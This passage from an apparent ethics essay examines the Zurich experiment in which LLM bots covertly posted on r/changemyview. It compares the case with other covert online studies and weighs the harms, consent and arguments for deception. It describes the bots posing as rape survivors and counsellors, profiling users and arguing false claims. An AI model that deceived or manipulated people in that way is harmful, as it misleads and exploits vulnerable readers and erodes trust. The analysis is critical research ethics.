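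If Morris's account is right, Koko deceived its users much less than the first reports suggested, though recipients might not have known that "Koko Bot" was an LLM. His account also makes his original remark hard to understand, because users who knew about the feature from the start would have had nothing to learn later. The dispute may partly be about who opted in, since a helper who presses a button to get a draft has chosen to use the tool, but the person who receives the message has not.

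Koko had already removed the feature by the time Morris described it, and there was no journal article to retract. The criticism damaged Koko's reputation for a while but led to no known penalty.

### False accounts on Twitter

Two experiments on Twitter, now called X, resembled the Zurich study more closely than any of these cases, and caused far less trouble. Kevin Munger, then at New York University, published the first in 2017. His subjects were white men who had used a racist slur against other Twitter users. He ran accounts that appeared to belong to white or Black men, some with many followers and others with few. When a subject used the slur, one of the accounts replied that there are "real people who are hurt" by such language. Subjects used the slur significantly less often after a reprimand from an apparently white man with many followers, but the other accounts had no clear effect.

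In 2021 Mohsen Mosleh, Cameron Martel, Dean Eckles and David Rand described a larger experiment on 2,000 Twitter users who had shared false political news. Accounts that seemed to belong to ordinary people replied politely that the story was untrue and linked to a fact-check. The corrections seem to have backfired. Over the next day, the corrected users retweeted news from less reliable sources, and their retweets became more partisan and more toxic.

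In both experiments, researchers used an invented persona to address real people and try to change their behavior, without their consent. The subjects could block the account, but this would not have removed them from the study, because the researchers could still read their public tweets.

In 2024 Dominik Bär, Abdurahman Maarouf and Stefan Feuerriegel reported a similar field experiment on 2,664 X users who had posted hate speech. Some users received a standard reply, and others received one that an LLM had tailored to their post. A standard warning about possible consequences reduced later hate speech, while the tailored replies did not reduce it and may have increased it. This experiment also attracted far less attention than the Zurich study did a year later.

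### Which features track the reaction

| Experiment | False identity | What the researchers tried to change | Rules broken | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2012 | None | Emotion in users' posts | None established | International outcry, expression of concern |
| Montana, 2014 | Official seal on a university mailing | Voting in two judicial races | State campaign law | Over 100 complaints, apology, $13,600 settlement |
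| Linux, 2020 | Invented contributors | Reviewers' decisions on code | The project's expectation of honest patches | Ban on the university, paper withdrawn |
| Koko, reported 2023 | Disputed | Users' distress | None established | Short public outcry |
| Munger, 2017 | Invented white and Black men | Use of a racist slur | No forum's own rules | Little |
| Mosleh and colleagues, 2021 | Invented Twitter users | Sharing of false news | No forum's own rules | Little |
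| Zurich, 2024–25 | Invented survivors, counsellors and others | Opinions | A forum's ban on undisclosed AI | Public outcry, legal threats, results withheld |

Apart from the disputed Koko trial, none of these experiments gave its subjects a practical way to leave and withdraw their data. The lack of one may have made people angrier in each case, but it explains almost nothing about why some experiments angered people more than others.

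Whether an experiment tried to change minds doesn't predict punishment well either. Both Twitter experiments tried to influence people and went largely unpunished, while the Minnesota researchers were punished for a study that tested only whether reviewers would notice a flaw.

Some experiments that used false identities caused an outcry and others did not, while Facebook's caused one without them. False identity may still affect how people feel about an experiment once they object to it. In The Atlantic's *'The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen'* (2025), several scholars commenting on the Zurich study thought it worse than Facebook's. Casey Fiesler said that people had been upset about Facebook, but that the Reddit experiment "felt a lot more personal". Facebook had hidden real posts by users' friends, whereas the Zurich bots replied to individual users and sometimes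 claimed to have suffered as they had.

The sensitivity of the subject fits the pattern somewhat better. The experiments that caused an outcry included ones on mood, mental health, elections and sexual violence. But they also included one on code review, an unemotional subject, while Munger's experiment on racist abuse caused little outcry.

Of the features in the table, rule-breaking most closely matches the consequences of each study, though not the amount of protest. The researchers in the Montana, Linux and r/changemyview cases broke rules that specific people were responsible for enforcing. A state commissioner, the kernel maintainers and the forum's moderators could each collect evidence, speak for those affected and impose some kind of penalty. Sen and colleagues also compare the Linux and Reddit cases, and say that research without consent or transparency can undermine a community's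 trust. Facebook had far more users, but they had no one in a similar role to represent them. Their anger led to a warning notice and a promise of internal review.

Sympathy for the subjects probably matters too. The people in the Twitter experiments had abused strangers or spread falsehoods, and many readers would have welcomed seeing them told off. By contrast, almost any English-speaking Facebook user could imagine having been in the 2012 experiment. This is a guess from a few cases, and nobody seems to have tested it, for example by describing the same covert experiment to different groups of readers and varying how likeable the subjects are.

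There are too few cases to separate these explanations, and the cases are not a fair sample because the best-known covert experiments are the ones that someone discovered and complained about. Munger's subjects may never have learned that they were in a study, so their silence is not evidence that they would have approved.

The strength of the reaction also does not match the measured harm. None of the Minnesota patches got past review, but the university lost its right to contribute and the researchers withdrew their paper. The experiment by Mosleh and colleagues apparently led some people to share lower-quality news than they otherwise would have with followers who were not in the study, yet the paper remains published.

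## Who was harmed, and how seriously?

Public anger is a poor guide to how much harm a covert experiment does, partly because people can be angry about a wrong that caused no harm. An action harms someone if it leaves them worse off, and wrongs them if it ignores their rights, even if nothing bad follows. A guest who reads his host's diary has wronged her, but if she never finds out and he tells nobody, it is hard to say how he has harmed her.

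Jaidka and Ahmed reproduce a comment in which one of the Zurich bots defended the chicken sold by the American retailer Costco. The Zurich researchers had made the original poster a research subject without asking, and let them think a human was replying. That wronged the poster, but a disagreement about the chicken's seasoning probably did no harm.

The released archive covers 1,515 threads, so the researchers wronged up to about 1,500 original posters (OPs) by experimenting on them without their consent. The harms are much harder to measure than the number of OPs wronged, and they differ between the OPs, other readers, the forum and later researchers.

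### Original posters

Sarah Gilbert, research director of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, discussed the experiment in *Engaging with Online Communities*, a CITI Program podcast episode. She said secret persuasion feels violating because it acts on a person's beliefs. She also thought people come to r/changemyview a little vulnerable, because they have chosen to let others question their assumptions.

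Casey Fiesler, the information scientist who rejected the "low risk" label, wrote that the discussion under the moderators' announcement showed the experiment had "resulted in harm", Retraction Watch reported. Users there called it "violating", "shameful" and "very disturbing", according to The Atlantic. These comments are good evidence that the news upset people, but weaker evidence about the original posters, because anyone could comment and many commenters may never have interacted with one of the bots.

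Profiling also wronged some OPs. If a third of the archived comments came from the personalised condition, the researchers profiled about 500 people. A profile would harm an OP if, for example, it leaked and an employer read it. No such leak has come to light, but Logan MacGregor, a moderator of the forum, told the podcast Community Signal that he still did not know whether the researchers would fully delete the data.

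The bots may also have left some OPs with worse beliefs. The bots reportedly earned 137 deltas, many presumably on everyday questions. The Atlantic mentions comments on whether pit bulls are aggressive because of their breed or their owners, and on whether living with one's parents is an answer to the housing crisis. Someone who changes their mind about pit bulls after reading a sound argument may be better off. But another bot argued that there was some merit in the conspiracy theory that explosives brought down the World Trade Center. If that comment persuaded anyone, the researchers left them with a false belief and never wrote to correct it.

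The researchers replied that a team member had checked every comment and that none advocated "harmful positions". This is hard to reconcile with the comment about the World Trade Center or the one that argued for killing people born with severe disabilities. Even a stricter reviewer could not have known which original posters had recently lost a child or survived an assault. Samia Hurst, the bioethicist interviewed in Horizons, said that people in the study could have been humiliated, or triggered by something the AI wrote.

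The researchers' other reply, that users had asked for counterarguments, is more convincing. Jaidka and Ahmed found some disagreement or correction in 93.3% of the comments. That would be cruel on a support forum for divorced people, but people who start threads on r/changemyview ask for it. Only those posters had asked, though, so the reply doesn't apply to anyone else who read the comments.

### Readers and invented testimony

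Some readers of r/changemyview have survived abuse. They could have come across the bot posing as a survivor who played down his assault, or another posing as a domestic violence counsellor. The second bot claimed that the most vulnerable women were those "sheltered by overprotective parents", according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*.

According to MacGregor, the researchers reasoned that people post such comments online all the time, so a few more would not traumatise anyone. The moderators disagreed, especially about the bot that posed as a trauma counsellor. The researchers have a point about distress, because the same words from a real survivor could have been just as painful to read.

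But a real survivor's comment would at least have been evidence of how one survivor felt, while the bot's was evidence of nothing, and readers had no way to tell. The counsellor's claim is more worrying because someone might act on it. A woman wondering whether her friend's boyfriend is dangerous might worry less because the friend had an independent childhood. Nobody has reported such a case, but one would be hard to find because the woman probably wouldn't remember where she got the idea.

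Invented testimony can also affect the groups the bots impersonated. Gilbert said that readers formed impressions of these groups without knowing whether the testimony came from a real person. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) likewise counts misrepresented marginalised groups among those the researchers failed. Now that users know about the bots, they may also doubt that a man who describes his own rape on the forum is a real person.

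The size of these harms depends on how many people read the comments and how many of the comments dealt with trauma. Jaidka and Ahmed counted the invented identities but did not separate the survivors from the ordinary jobs and nationalities. MacGregor could not say with any confidence how many people had seen the comments. A single comment in a popular thread can have thousands of readers, so the researchers' point that they posted little compared with the rest of the forum does not show that few people read their comments.

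### Trust in the forum

The moderators called r/changemyview "a decidedly human space". Gilbert explained how bots could damage such a place even if every comment they posted was reasonable. People who post their views may stop coming if they doubt that they are talking to people. Those who answer them may stop too, because there is little point in spending a long time on a good reply if a bot can produce something similar instantly.

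By the researchers' figures, their bots wrote roughly one in every 500 to 700 contributions to the forum. MacGregor's estimate of tens of thousands of comments a day would make the share even smaller. He also said the moderators were shutting down other bots every day. The experiment therefore added very little to the number of bots on the forum.

Even a small number of bots can damage trust widely, however. If one comment in 500 comes from a bot that nobody can recognise, a user may reasonably doubt any of the 500. One reader of Retraction Watch answered that this trust was already misplaced and the experiment merely exposed that. This is partly right, since people who know about a risk can guard against it. But the moderators could have warned users about AI comments without a secret experiment, and the experiment was itself one reason the trust was misplaced.

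MacGregor noticed one of the bots before he became a moderator. He thought it was part of a foreign government's disinformation campaign, although its comments made little sense as propaganda. He did not report it, and later felt guilty about that. The researchers took the fact that nobody had raised a concern as evidence that their bots had blended in, and his account weakens that inference.

Some of the damage to trust came from people finding out about the experiment. The Atlantic reports that the researchers had asked to debrief the forum themselves, and a moderator said the researchers seemed surprised by the moderators' negative reaction. Researchers who deceive people and plan to tell them afterwards know that the disclosure is part of the study, so they should count the distress it is likely to cause among the study's harms.

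As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a survey of the forum's users about the experiment or a comparison of activity before and after the disclosure, so the size of the harm to trust is unmeasured. MacGregor described the users' reaction as "collective outrage", which fits the comments journalists quoted. But users who did not care had little reason to comment, and those who had already left in disgust may not have commented either.

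A drop in activity would also be hard to interpret. The experiment began around the 2024 US presidential election, and MacGregor said the forum was very busy then. Fewer comments in the summer of 2025 might only mean that people had less politics to argue about. A researcher could compare r/changemyview with other political forums over the same months, or count how often its users accused each other of being AI. Even then, it would be difficult to separate the effect of this experiment from that of the general spread of AI-written text.

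The best-documented harm is the extra work done by the volunteers who run the forum. They read the researchers' abstract and ethics documents, spent about a week agreeing on a response, and wrote several drafts of their complaint. After the announcement they answered users' questions and received some hate mail. When a user asked about accounts missing from the published list, MacGregor posted them. He also removed a death threat from the discussion. One of the researchers told a colleague that the team was receiving dozens of death threats, so the researchers were harmed too, though the people who made the threats are to blame for that.

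### Later researchers

Amy Bruckman, who has studied online communities at the Georgia Institute of Technology for more than two decades, and other scholars told The Atlantic that the uproar could undermine more conventional research on how AI influences people. MacGregor feared the same thing, saying the experiment had created distrust of the people best equipped to help online communities deal with AI.

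According to the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, technology companies have previously cited fears about unethical research when restricting independent studies and threatening scientists, even though they experiment on their own users. Those fears came partly from Facebook's experiment on emotions and the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used data from millions of Facebook profiles. Reddit matters to researchers because, as Gilbert noted, it is one of the few large platforms that still give them open access to data. She estimated that hundreds of teams use it every year.

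If the experiment made Reddit or its moderators much less willing to help researchers, the loss to research could outlast its other effects. That is only a possibility so far. The r/changemyview moderators still welcomed researchers who asked first, and nobody seems to have counted how many requests Reddit's communities accepted before and after April 2025.

### Why individual consent misses harm to a community

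An OP's consent would not have covered the other people in the thread. Even if every OP had agreed in advance to hear from a bot that might invent a life story, other readers would still have come across the supposed rape survivor. People who had spent an hour on a reply would still have competed with a machine for the OP's attention without knowing it.

MacGregor thought the researchers had overlooked this because they considered only whether a comment might traumatise an individual. He wanted AI research to move beyond ethics based on individuals. *Do Know Harm*, an article on the ethics of studying online communities, uses the flawed patches sent to Linux developers as an example of research with global benefits and local burdens. The Zurich experiment was similar, because anyone worried about AI persuasion might learn from it but only the forum's members had to deal with the bots.

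These questions were already familiar to people who study online behaviour. Fiesler, Vitak and Zimmer (2025) write in *The Ethics of Consent* that computing researchers have examined subjects including the debriefing of large groups and bots that take part in field experiments.

With community consent, the forum would decide as well as its individual members. Gilbert, like Hurst, said the researchers should have gone to the moderators first. She thought this study was risky enough that, even with the moderators' agreement, the researchers should also have notified each person afterwards and let them withdraw their data. Her laboratory has software that does this on a large scale. She would not use it for every study, because Reddit users would soon tire of messages about research that had barely affected them.

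### Who can speak for the forum?

Most of the forum's 3.8 million subscribers are not active at any one time. The moderators usually decide by consensus, but they do not always agree with each other or with the users. MacGregor said that, unlike most of the team, he thought the researchers had meant well. Some users thought the moderators should have disclosed the experiment sooner, and many objected to their decision to keep the researchers' names secret.

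This makes it doubtful that the moderators' agreement alone could have counted as everyone's consent, though they were entitled to refuse the experiment on the forum's behalf. Refusing requires much less authority, because a user who would have enjoyed arguing with a bot could still have volunteered for another study, whereas if the moderators had agreed, a user who objected would have become a subject anyway. Similarly, a head teacher can turn a researcher away without consulting the parents, but that doesn't entitle her to sign the pupils up.

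Giving every community a veto over research would cause problems in other cases. Gilbert thought concealment was justified, for example, when a transgender researcher studying hostility to transgender people might be harassed if she had to announce herself to the people she was studying. She was also wary of giving Reddit too much power over research, because some studies may reveal that the company is doing harm. Neither concern applied to r/changemyview. The researchers do not appear to have faced any danger in asking permission, and they were not investigating misconduct by the moderators.

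Communities can also set terms for researchers in advance. Gilbert helps moderate AskHistorians, a Reddit forum where people answer questions about history in depth. Its moderators worked with researchers at the University of Minnesota to study what the community valued, and turned the results into a public policy on research. IndianCountry, a forum for Indigenous people, has had its own policy for years. Moderators can enforce these policies only by banning accounts. Gilbert would like ethics committees to treat a breach as grounds for a complaint, which would give moderators more influence.

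Another reader of Retraction Watch suggested that a policy could cover deception too, drawing on the philosopher Sissela Bok's idea that people can consent to a type of secret without knowing the details. The moderators of r/changemyview could ask users whether they would allow studies in which some unlabelled comments came from an AI, provided that the researchers explained everything afterwards. The reader expected most of them to say no. If most said yes, the forum could still let the others join a list of users whose posts the bots must not reply to, but those users would still come across the bots in other people's threads.

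## Can deceiving people be justified in order to learn how AI manipulates them?

The users of r/changemyview never agreed to let researchers deceive them, so anyone defending the Zurich experiment has to show that the deception was justified anyway. The arguments for deception are strong in some settings, such as secret tests for racial discrimination by employers, but most of them depend on conditions that the Zurich experiment did not meet.

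### The value of the knowledge

The researchers defended the experiment mainly by its importance to society. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. People will use LLMs to manipulate the public.
2. Platforms and governments can protect the public better if they know how well this works.
3. Researchers can find that out only by experimenting on people who do not know about the experiment.
4. The experiment does much less harm than the manipulation it helps to prevent.

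Anyone who accepts all four claims has a good reason to allow the experiment, unless they think deception is wrong whatever its results. Few people would dispute that manipulators will use LLMs, but the other three claims are less certain.

Learning how AI manipulates people protects them only if someone can act on what is learned. *Can AI Change Your View?* advised platforms to detect AI accounts, verify content and be more transparent. That advice would have been just as sound if the bots had earned deltas no more often than people do, because someone who can produce thousands of average arguments for almost nothing is already a threat. The bots' high delta rates made the advice seem more urgent but gave platforms little help in following it.

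Covert experiments are also probably not the only way to learn how AI manipulates people. The researchers cited earlier studies in which LLMs matched or outdid human persuaders, changed opinions durably and got people to take real actions. If awareness of being studied biased those results only slightly, a covert experiment adds little. Researchers can measure that bias, and it would have made sense to do so before deciding that only deception would work. The CMV Mod Team objected more bluntly that the absence of earlier field experiments was no excuse for running this one.

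Knowing how AI manipulates people can also help manipulators. The researchers described their system in enough detail for a competent programmer to build something similar, and acknowledged that others could misuse persuasive LLMs. Computer-security researchers face the same problem when they publish a software flaw, but they often publish anyway because someone can then fix it. The benefit to defenders is less certain here because there is no similar fix for people's tendency to believe a moving story.

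The case for deceiving people is strongest when a particular decision depends on the answer. Suppose an election authority has to decide whether to require labels on AI-written campaign messages, and studies of volunteers have produced conflicting results. A short covert test on a minor local issue, followed by a full explanation to everyone involved, might settle the question. Because the decision is known beforehand, people outside the research team could judge how useful the answer would be before the test began.

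### Manipulators already do it

The researchers pointed out that anyone can already misuse LLMs and that their own bots posted little. This suggests another argument for the study, which is that users of a large forum encounter undisclosed bots anyway, so the study added only a small risk, and useful knowledge justifies a risk that small.

Sen and colleagues describe a similar situation in medicine. Where a disease is common, volunteers whom doctors deliberately infect may face little more danger than their neighbours, though that danger may still be considerable. Doctors can mention this low additional risk when they ask for volunteers, but it does not entitle them to infect people secretly.

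The argument is good evidence about the amount of harm, but it does not show that the researchers had a right to act as they did. A criminologist who steals wallets in a busy station to study how the victims react adds little to each traveller's chance of losing a wallet. But he has still stolen from people, even if he returns the wallets with the money inside, and however many other thieves are in the station.

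If malicious bots are so common, researchers could study those instead. r/changemyview's moderators remove bots every day and could in principle share the bots' comments with researchers, along with the replies and any deltas. Without random assignment, such a study would provide weaker evidence about cause and effect, but the manipulators would be real and the researchers would not have to deceive anyone.

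### Companies do it without asking

Technology companies constantly test how to influence their users, rarely ask them first, and keep many of the results to themselves. Some argue that if universities are not allowed to run similar experiments, companies will learn how AI persuades people without the public finding out.

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a network that defends researchers' right to study technology's effects, accepts much of this. In its statement on the Zurich experiment, it said companies were probably running many more unethical experiments with generative AI, with even less oversight than academics have. It gave no evidence for this, and secret experiments are hard to count. It still called the Zurich experiment unethical without qualification, and said good intentions do not release researchers from their duties to participants.

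The Coalition wants the same openness from scientists, companies and private individuals who experiment on the public. It asked ethics boards, journals and peer reviewers to take special care with generative AI. It also asked regulators and technology companies to support disclosure of digital experiments, and mentioned the transparency provisions of a Minnesota law on social media as a possible model. It pointed out that Reddit communities and scientists have worked together for years, to the benefit of both. On this view, covert experiments erode the trust that public-interest research needs.

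A disclosure rule would deal with the companies' advantage more directly than letting academics deceive people. Companies own the platforms and hold far more data, so a few covert university experiments would hardly reduce that advantage. But disclosure afterwards only tells people that someone has experimented on them. The Coalition did not say in its statement whether companies should have to ask people's consent first.

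A better version of the argument from company practice is that punishing only the experiments that come to light encourages secrecy. Facebook met an outcry when it published the results of its News Feed experiment, whereas a company that ran the same test and said nothing would have met none. In 2014 the bioethicist Michelle Meyer and five co-authors, with another 28 signatories, published a partial defence of that experiment in *Nature* under the title *Misjudgements will drive social trials underground*. The argument has less force for academics, who usually need to publish, but the Zurich researchers did report themselves to the moderators, and a team in the same position today might say nothing.

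### The A/B illusion

Meyer also thinks people judge experiments by a double standard. Meyer (2015) points out in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* that businesses, doctors and lawmakers constantly introduce new practices, usually without evidence that they work. If one of them instead gives some people version A and others version B to see which is better, the public becomes suspicious, even though it would have accepted either version for everyone. Meyer calls this mistake the "A/B illusion", after A/B testing, the usual name for such comparisons in business.

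*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment by Pearson Education, which sells teaching software. The company randomly assigned schools to one of three versions of its software, two with encouraging messages for students and one without. Nobody seems to have complained when the software had no messages, and few people would have complained if Pearson had added them for everyone. But the comparison drew public criticism, even though it produced the useful finding that students who received no encouragement attempted more problems.

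Meyer and colleagues tested the idea in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In the first, people read about a hospital director who wanted to reduce infections by reminding doctors of standard safety precautions. Some read that he would print the precautions on every doctor's badge, some that he would hang a poster in every treatment room, and some that he would assign patients to one or the other at random. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), the badge scored 3.93, the poster 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

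The researchers also analysed participants' written reasons in four of the studies. None of the descriptions mentioned consent, but 18% of people who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told those affected, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy. It is hard to see why a director should need patients' permission to test the poster on half the wards but not to hang it on all of them.

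Critics thought the averages were misleading. If half the participants love the badge and hate the poster, and the other half feel the reverse, each policy gets a middling average. But every participant expects the experiment to give half the patients something bad, so all of them rate it poorly. They would be reasonably objecting to one of the treatments, not falling for an illusion. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) reported in *Experimentation Aversion* that the aversion disappeared in all seven scenarios they examined once they corrected the analysis.

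Meyer's group then had the same people rate both policies and the experiment. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, surveyed 1,955 people about five scenarios. In four, participants on average rated the experiment below even the policy they liked less. Across the scenarios, 24% objected to the experiment but to neither policy. But 37% ranked the experiment best of the three choices, so the public is divided about experiments.

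Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* describes a later project by three researchers who doubted that people are generally averse to experiments. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied that the project's null results could not support such a broad conclusion, partly because its long descriptions of hospitals may have made participants stop paying attention. The evidence suggests that some people sometimes object to harmless experiments.

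This does little to defend the Zurich researchers, because the illusion concerns treatments that people would accept if everyone received them. If the researchers had dropped the random assignment, stopped counting deltas, and sent the personalised bot to every new post on r/changemyview, users would have objected at least as strongly. They did not want anyone to guess their ethnicity or tell them a false story about rape, whether or not this produced data. Meyer and colleagues also say that it is often reasonable to demand consent before anyone imposes an untested policy.

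Meyer's argument also assumes that the practitioner would otherwise introduce one of the versions for everybody. If the hospital director runs no experiment, he will still put the safety precautions on either the badge or the poster. But without their experiment, the Zurich researchers would not have exposed users to any of the three kinds of bot.

One of Meyer and colleagues' examples has a similar weakness. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid revealed that it had told some badly matched users that they were good matches, to see whether the suggestion alone would make them get on. Meyer and colleagues list the resulting anger among the controversies that fit their pattern. But few people would use a dating site that gave everyone false scores, so many critics were probably objecting to the lie.

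A version of the illusion may still explain part of the anger at the Zurich team. The moderators objected to the experiment as well as the bots, writing that people do not come to the forum "to be experimented upon". Someone who isn't bothered by a marketer's fake product review but is outraged by a professor's fake comment may be reacting to the word "experiment". Meyer's argument would apply much better to a forum that allowed labelled AI comments and wanted to compare two honest ways of labelling them.

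### Undercover tests of employers and landlords

Many people accept deception when researchers use it to expose discrimination. For a study published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. Résumés with typically white names received about 50% more callbacks than similar ones with typically Black names. American civil rights groups use the same method on landlords. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that a Black woman who had posed as a renter could sue over false information about vacancies, though she never meant to rent a flat.

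A defender of the Zurich researchers could argue from these cases that lack of consent is not enough to condemn a study. Most people think these audits are right, even though they deceive people who have not consented. The deception is necessary because an employer who knew about the test would treat every applicant fairly during it.

Audits that send employers false job applications to detect discrimination have features that the Zurich experiment lacked. Employers already have a legal duty not to discriminate, and the audit tests whether they comply. An honest employer loses a few minutes on a false application. The original posters on r/changemyview had no comparable duty to the researchers or the public, and nobody suspected them of wrongdoing. They were potential victims of the manipulation under study. Deceiving them to learn about it is closer to sending Black applicants false job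 offers to find out how disappointed they will be.

People are also less tolerant of audits when the subjects are not suspected of wrongdoing and have much to lose. In 2001 a Columbia Business School professor studying how businesses handle complaints wrote to 240 New York restaurants, falsely claiming that their food had poisoned him. Restaurant owners feared for their reputations, and he and the school apologised.

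The comparison with audits would support other studies of AI persuasion. Reddit says it removes deceptive accounts, so a researcher might test whether it does, using accounts that post only dull and harmless comments. LLM makers claim to prevent misuse, so a researcher could use invented posting histories to test whether a model will guess a stranger's ethnicity when the instructions falsely state that the stranger has consented. The Zurich team's profiling step came close to such a test, but it used real people's posting histories.

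### Using people

The main moral objection to deception comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that we must never treat people merely as means to our ends. This objection applies even when deception causes no harm. A passenger uses a taxi driver as a means of getting home, but the driver knows what the passenger wants and can refuse the fare. Someone who does not know about a plan cannot refuse to be part of it. People who started threads on r/changemyview thought they were having a conversation and did not know that researchers were using them to measure AI persuasion.

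In 1967, the social psychologist Herbert Kelman made a similar complaint about his own field. In *Human Use of Human Subjects*, he argued that psychologists had come to use deception almost routinely, and did things to their subjects that they would never do to other people they met. He also thought deception would ruin the method, because subjects who expect tricks stop behaving naturally. He wanted psychologists to treat each deception as a serious matter and to develop methods, such as role-playing, that rely on the subject's cooperation, but he did not call for a complete ban.

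Diana Baumrind, a developmental psychologist, took a stricter position in 1985, based on the consequences of a general rule allowing deception. A single deceptive study may well do more good than harm, but if psychologists lie whenever they expect a good result, their subjects lose control over what happens to them and the public loses a reason to believe psychologists. Researchers also tend to overrate the value of their own work, so a rule that lets them weigh each case for themselves will permit too much deception.

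One reply is that people who are deceived often do not mind. In a 1988 review, the psychologist Larry Christensen found that participants in deceptive experiments generally did not object to being misled, and that some enjoyed these studies more than honest ones. This weakens the claim that deception always insults people. But those participants had mostly volunteered for an experiment and received an explanation at the end, so it would be risky to assume that people who had not volunteered would feel the same.

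Another reply is that a deception is acceptable if the person would have consented to it. People deceive their friends to give them surprise parties, and this is usually fine because they know the friend well enough to be confident that she would agree. The volunteer in the reading-speed study, who was really helping to test memory for advertisements, would probably have come to the laboratory even if told this. The Zurich researchers hid their use of AI, which mattered much more to their subjects, who had chosen a forum that banned undisclosed AI text.

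This test is more useful than a general ban on deception because it allows small concealments that almost nobody would mind, but rules out hiding a fact that would make people refuse. It does not explain why deceiving a racist landlord is acceptable, since he would certainly refuse. That justification has to come from his duty to his tenants.

### What the public would accept in advance

To stop deceivers from judging their own cases, Sissela Bok argued in *Lying* (1978) that people who plan to deceive should ask whether they could defend the practice publicly to reasonable people, including those they would deceive. She thought officials in a democracy should use deceptive practices only if the public can debate and accept them beforehand. Unmarked police cars are an example. Drivers do not know which cars belong to the police, but they know unmarked cars exist and can ask their representatives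 to ban them.

The public can debate a type of study without learning when or where one takes place, so Bok's test avoids the usual objection that asking people would spoil the experiment. In medicine, for example, American regulations allow some trials of emergency treatment on patients who cannot consent, such as those unconscious after a cardiac arrest. Before such a trial begins, the researchers must consult the communities the patients will come from and announce the trial publicly. The treatment must also offer the patients themselves a prospect of benefit, a protection the OPs did not have.

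But a public debate can reach a bad decision. If some people dislike experiments even when they accept everything being tested, as Meyer's group found, a forum might vote against a harmless and useful study. A majority might also accept deception that mostly affects a minority, such as bots that invent stories about sexual assault. So Bok's test is better at stopping bad deceptions than at identifying every good one.

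The Zurich experiment failed even the most lenient test of public justification. The closest equivalent to a public decision on r/changemyview was its rule against undisclosed AI text, which the researchers knew about. They defended the experiment publicly only after the moderators had exposed it.

### Social challenge studies

Sen and colleagues offer a more practical way to decide by adapting the standards for medical trials that infect volunteers. Their definition of a social challenge study covers "honeypots" (computer systems that researchers leave open to watch attackers break in) and surveys that ask about conspiracy theories. It also covers the Zurich experiment, because the definition includes deliberate exposure to deception or loss of privacy.

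Their proposal treats even mild exposure as having a dose and possible side effects. They cite an experiment by Clifford and Sullivan (2023), who asked a survey panel 18 questions about conspiracy theories and followed its members over several weeks. Being asked the questions raised belief in the conspiracies by 3%, but most of the increase disappeared when the survey offered a choice between the conspiracy and another explanation.

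To have a good rationale, a social challenge study should address a real social concern, have a sound design and lead to practical ways of reducing harm. The Zurich researchers chose an important subject and registered their study in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. But the design was weak for comparing bots with people, the comparison they emphasised most, and their practical advice did not depend much on the results.

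Sen and colleagues admit that the "no alternative" condition is harder to apply in social science than in medicine, because social scientists nearly always have some other method, such as simulations or old forum posts. They ask whether the alternatives would give knowledge of equal validity, scale and realism. Applied literally, this test has the same weakness as the American practicability condition, because a researcher who insists on perfect realism will always pass.

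If researchers must justify each deception separately, the condition is stricter, and the invented life stories would fail it even if the researchers' silence towards the OPs passed. Sen and colleagues also want researchers to document the alternatives they considered and explain why these were inadequate. The Zurich researchers criticised earlier experiments in their abstract but did not describe any attempt to make an experiment with consent more realistic.

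Sen and colleagues accept that the public interest may sometimes justify research without individual consent, and that researchers may also go ahead if consent is impossible and taking part does not affect people's autonomy. The Zurich researchers could appeal to the first exception but hardly to the second, since trying to change someone's opinion with a false story plainly affects that person's autonomy. Where individual consent is impractical, Sen and colleagues recommend substitutes such as permission from moderators, a public notice or a way to opt out, none of which the Zurich researchers used.

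Even a justified study should limit how many people it reaches, how often it reaches them and how upsetting the material is. The Zurich researchers reported four months of comments on 1,061 posts, considerably more than the one month and 404 threads that Sen and colleagues describe in their summary of the experiment. Most original posters received only one comment, which counts in the researchers' favour. But a single comment can be very upsetting, and the researchers could easily have reduced that risk by rejecting drafts about rape and abuse.

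Deceptive experiments can put people outside the study at risk. Doctors can isolate infected volunteers until they are no longer contagious, but researchers cannot contain a public comment that way. Sen and colleagues worry that a participant in a misinformation study might repeat a false claim to friends, and on Reddit anyone could read the bots' comments directly. Reddit also licenses its users' posts to AI companies, so the bots' invented testimony may have been used to train other models. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the researchers had no way to prevent it.

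Medical researchers also screen volunteers and turn away anyone the infection could seriously harm. Sen and colleagues leave open what a "healthy" participant would be online. Covert researchers cannot ask subjects about their health or past, but they can screen posts. The Zurich system already rejected posts that needed recent knowledge to answer, and a similar filter could have rejected posts about sexual violence, bereavement or mental illness. It would have missed some vulnerable people, such as an abuse survivor who had posted about teachers' pay. It also would not have protected other readers unless the researchers had kept those subjects out of the bots' replies too.

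## How much do consent and awareness change what is measured?

The Zurich researchers' case for secrecy depended on the claim that people respond differently when they know they are in a study. *Can AI Change Your View?* does not estimate how large this bias is, or say whether it makes AI look more or less persuasive than it is. The cause of the bias also matters, because researchers can remove some causes without hiding the whole experiment.

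### What each kind of study estimates

Suppose a message argues for charging people to drive into a city centre, and Y is a person's support for the charge on a scale from 0 to 100. Someone worried about AI propaganda wants to know the real-world effect, R:

R = average of (Y with the message − Y without it), over everyone who meets the message in ordinary life

These people know nothing of any study. They meet the message in the sense that it appears on their screens, and they may or may not read it. A study with consent estimates a different quantity, S:

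S = average of (Y with the message − Y with a comparison), over the volunteers who finish the study

Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the message, so researchers randomly assign people to groups and compare the averages. This makes S a fair estimate for those volunteers under those conditions, but it does not make S equal to R. For the same message, the gap between them has four main parts:

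S − R = volunteering + awareness of the study + awareness of the AI + attention

Volunteers may be easier or harder to persuade than other people. They know someone is studying them, and usually that an AI is speaking. They also have to read the message to finish the study. Any bias from these differences is positive if it makes the study overstate the real effect and negative if it makes the study understate it.

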